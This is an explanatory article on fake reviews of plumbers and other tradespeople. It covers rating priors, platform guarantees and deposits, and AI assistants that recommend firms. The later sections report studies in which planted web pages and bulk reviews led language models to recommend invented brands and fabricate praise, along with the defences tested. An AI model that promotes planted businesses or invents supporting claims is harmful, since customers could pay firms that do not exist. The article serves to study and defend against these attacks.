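Statisticians call *m* the prior average. IMDb, the film site, long published a formula of this kind for its list of top films, but no big home-services platform seems to publish one. Suppose that a platform uses *k* = 20 and *m* = 4.2:

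| Firm | Plain average | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ten genuine reviews averaging 3.8 | 3.80 | 4.07 |
| The same firm with 14 fake five-star reviews | 4.50 | 4.36 |
| Invented firm with one fake review | 5.00 | 4.24 |
| Invented firm with 40 fake reviews | 5.00 | 4.73 |
| Honest newcomer with ten reviews averaging 4.8 | 4.80 | 4.40 |
| Honest newcomer with a single one-star review | 1.00 | 4.05 |
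| Established firm with 200 reviews averaging 4.8 | 4.80 | 4.75 |

With the prior, the 14 fakes raise the plumber's score by 0.3 stars instead of 0.7, and a single fake no longer gives an invented firm a perfect score. The prior also reduces the damage an extortionist can threaten. Three fake one-star reviews would cut a ten-review firm's plain average from 4.5 to 3.7, but its score with the prior only from 4.3 to 4.0.

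The drawback of a prior is that good newcomers look ordinary for a long time. An honest plumber whose customers give 4.8 stars on average needs 20 reviews to reach 4.5, which takes nearly seven months at three a month. An invented plumber needs 12 fake reviews, which cost S$60. In general, the prior adds *k*(*t* − *m*) / (5 − *t*) to the number of fakes needed to reach a target *t*. Raising *k* to 100 would raise the invented plumber's cost to S$300, but the honest one would need 100 reviews, or almost three years. Firms need more reviews under a prior, and a cheat can buy them while an honest newcomer can't. A prior works much better on a platform where each fake costs $30 than on one where it costs S$5.

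Other ways of making the average more robust also have problems. A median is hard to move with a few fakes, but most reviews have five stars, so nearly every plumber would have a median of five. Counting only recent reviews shows customers whether a firm is still good, but it leaves fewer genuine reviews in the average, so fakes can outweigh them more easily.

Many readers apply this last filter themselves. In *Local Consumer Review Survey 2026* (Murphy, 2026), 74% of 1,002 American adults said they look for reviews from the past three months. A 3.8-star firm with 200 genuine reviews needs 280 five-star fakes to raise its overall average to 4.5, but if it gets three genuine reviews a month, it needs only 13 to raise its average for the last three months to the same level. In the same survey, 47% said they won't use a business with fewer than 20 reviews, which gives new firms a strong reason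 to fake their first 20.

### Money at risk

A guarantee makes the platform pay when a job goes wrong, so the platform has a reason to vet its tradespeople. Google ran the best-known guarantee until November 7, 2025. It could refund unhappy customers who had found the firm through Local Services Ads, up to a lifetime limit of $2,000 each in the United States. Refunds were at Google's "absolute and sole discretion" and didn't cover damage to property, cancellations or dissatisfaction with the price. The price exclusion would have ruled out many victims of the locksmith scam. Google does not seem to have published how much it paid out.

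Thumbtack still has a guarantee, which offers up to $1,000 back if a professional doesn't do the job as agreed and up to $100,000 if they negligently damage the customer's property. Customers have 45 days to report an unsatisfactory job and 14 days to report damage. The damage cover excludes faulty installation, so a badly fitted pipe would come under the $1,000 guarantee. When it started its guarantee, Thumbtack (2016) advertised cover of $1 million but gave customers only 72 hours to report damage.

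Customers must also prove that they hired the professional through Thumbtack by providing the original request, the quote, and a message, contract or invoice showing that they agreed to the job. Thumbtack therefore asks for much better evidence when it might have to pay $1,000 than when it publishes one of those ten outside reviews. A platform could use the same documents to verify reviews.

A refundable deposit would cost a dishonest tradesperson money directly, whereas a guarantee does so only if the platform recovers the payout. The business would hand over, say, $500 when it creates a listing and lose it if the listing or its reviews turn out to be fake. Deposits are attractive against invented firms because the platform wouldn't need to find the owner or go to court. On 15,000 profiles, the number in the Premium Home Service case, the deposits would come to $7.5 million. If each profile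 brought in seven customers who paid $49 to $149 for a visit, it earned $343 to $1,043 in visit fees, and losing the deposit would wipe out much or all of that.

The same $500 deposit would hardly deter a real plumber who expects 14 fake reviews to earn him $3,150 a year. Even if the platform caught him every time, deterring him would take a deposit of about $3,000, which many honest newcomers don't have. Deposits also invite sabotage, because a rival could spend S$70 on obvious fake reviews to make a competitor lose $500. No large home services platform seems to use deposits against review fraud, though some American states require licensed contractors to post a bond that customers can claim against.

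Public warnings, such as the Yelp alerts and Google penalties described earlier, threaten a firm's reputation rather than its money, so they work mainly on real firms and can also be used for sabotage. The public seems to favour harsher treatment. In Murphy's survey, 57% wanted review platforms to ban businesses caught using fake reviews, and 46% wanted Google to remove them from its search results.

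### When an AI assistant names the plumber

All these designs assume that a customer looks at a list of firms and their ratings. An AI assistant may instead read the reviews and name two or three firms. In a survey run by BrightLocal, which sells local marketing tools, Murphy found that 45% of respondents had used ChatGPT or a similar tool for local recommendations, up from 6% a year earlier. The rise is probably real but smaller than that. Reported use of Apple Maps also nearly doubled, from 14% to 27%, and several older review sites gained too, so this year's respondents may have ticked more boxes.

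Yext's *2026 Consumer Search Behaviors Report* found that only 5% of AI users go directly from an AI answer to a purchase. Someone locked out at midnight probably checks less than most people before hiring a locksmith.

An assistant's recommendation may be no better than its sources. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets*, asked models to recommend doctors, nursing homes, hospitals and financial advisers in the 100 largest American metropolitan areas. They then looked up each name in the official register for that city. The table shows the share of recommendations by one commercial model, GPT-5.6 Terra, that matched a real provider:

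| | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11% | 64% |
| Nursing homes | 33% | 71% |
| Hospitals | 48% | 53% |
| Financial advisers | 44% | 52% |

These rates are somewhat too low, because the method counts suburban and renamed providers as misses. But the gap between memory and search is large for doctors and nursing homes, which have little written about them online. The same is probably true of most plumbers. The invented entries also looked convincing, and 46% of the doctors this model got wrong from memory had the name of a real clinician in another city. Companies may be tempted to skip search because the same prompts cost about eight cents each with it and one cent without it.

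The study didn't cover home trades, but its restaurant results are a warning for any business that people choose by reviews. The restaurants that assistants recommended had 2.9 to 5.3 times as many Google reviews as a typical restaurant, but their ratings were only about a tenth of a star higher. If assistants treat plumbers the same way, they will favour firms with many reviews, which helps established firms and anyone who buys reviews in bulk.

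Search makes the names an assistant recommends more likely to be real, but it also exposes the assistant to whatever people have planted online. In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) measured how easily planted text changes a recommendation. They collected ten web pages for each of 225 products and services, replaced the main brand in the top three with an invented one, then gave the pages to 12 language models and asked for recommendations.

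Every model recommended some of the invented brands, at rates from 13% to 74%. On average, the models recommended 23% of the fakes among phones and computers, 61% among personal services and 82% among restaurants. They recommended the fewest fakes where they already had information about the real brands, which is unlikely for plumbers. When the researchers changed only one page, the change had little effect unless that page was the first result, and even then the most vulnerable models recommended the fake only 27% of the time. But more than half of the first results came from forums, blogs and similar sites where anyone with an account can post.

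Newer or larger models weren't reliably safer. The fakes misled Gemini 3.1 Pro three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash, and two models did worse with reasoning switched on. Some models also invented praise that wasn't on the planted pages, such as a claim that a technical community often recommended the product.

The experiment gave the models pages that the researchers had already altered, so it doesn't show how hard it is to get a planted page to the top of a search. In a small town with few pages about plumbers, it may be easy. The main test was also limited to Chinese and to local services in Shenzhen, though a smaller English version that included San Francisco restaurants had similar results. Fraudsters were already using this tactic in March 2026, when Chinese state television showed operators who seeded fake reviews online and got an invented brand into assistants' top recommendations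 within hours.

Adding a warning to the recommendation wouldn't do much to protect the customer. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), another test of planted web content, counts an answer as an endorsement even if it includes general advice such as "test it yourself". This seems right, since a homeowner who reads "check their licence first" below a locksmith's name will probably still call the locksmith.

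Luo and Chen tried four defences:

- **Telling the model to distrust unfamiliar brands** raised the rate of fake recommendations by 10.5 percentage points on average, apparently because it made the models pay more attention to the fake.
- **Accepting only brands that the model could have named without the web** removed 95% of the fakes, but also 68% of the genuine recommendations.
- **Requiring a brand to appear in four of the ten pages** removed 90% of the fakes and 63% of the genuine recommendations.
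- **Moving professionally edited pages up and user-written ones down** removed no genuine recommendations, but cut the rate of fake ones only from 50% to 42% among the six models tested.

The two filters have the same weakness as a strong prior average. They demand a record that an honest new plumber doesn't have yet.

Reviews can mislead an assistant in a similar way. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) describes how repeated reviews that mention no specific feature can change an AI recommender's ranking without adding any evidence. Its defence combines claims about the same feature, so that repeating them counts for less. This should reduce the effect of 40 copies of "Great service!", but a language model can easily write 40 reviews that each praise something different. The defence might also discount honest agreement, even though 200 customers all saying that a plumber arrives on time is good evidence that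 he does.

Under *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. In the document's example, a comparison service should tell customers how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers. Links with suppliers may matter most in home services, because an assistant could favour plumbers who buy leads from its owner, and a customer who sees only three names could not tell. *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a CMA research paper, calls this the risk that the agent is not a "faithful servant". It concludes that steering people in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be unlawful.

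The guidance is less detailed about assistants that aren't designed to mislead but rely on fake reviews. It calls for accurate results and regular human checks, but doesn't specify how much a company must do to confirm that a recommended plumber exists. The British ban on publishing misleading information drawn from reviews might cover an assistant's summary of them, but no court or regulator has decided whether it does.

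Resisting fake reviews and listings has become more urgent since Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in Britain on November 24, 2026. CMA (2026) said the same day that suppliers must tell users about the risks and limitations of such agents and let them control how much the agent does alone. It also said that Meta had made its terms fairer after talks with the CMA. An agent that can book and pay as well as recommend could send a customer's money to a firm that doesn't exist before the customer has read any reviews.

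But an assistant could also look up a firm in an official register, which homeowners rarely do. In the study by Ibrahim and Zaki, 88% of search-based answers about nursing homes cited a government source, mostly Medicare's quality ratings. The recommended homes averaged 4.4 out of five stars on that scale, compared with 2.9 for all homes in those areas. Answers about doctors hardly ever cited a government source, and the study found no clear sign that the recommended doctors were better than average. The citations may not be the cause, but the pattern suggests that official records lead to better choices.

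Ibrahim and Zaki want assistants to tell users what kind of source supports a business name, and to refuse to name any business when they can't search. An assistant that checked the Illinois register would not have found "Brewer Plumbing and Rodding", one of the unregistered names in the case against Premium Home Service. When a name is registered, the assistant would still need to confirm that the phone number belongs to that firm, because scammers also use real firms' names.
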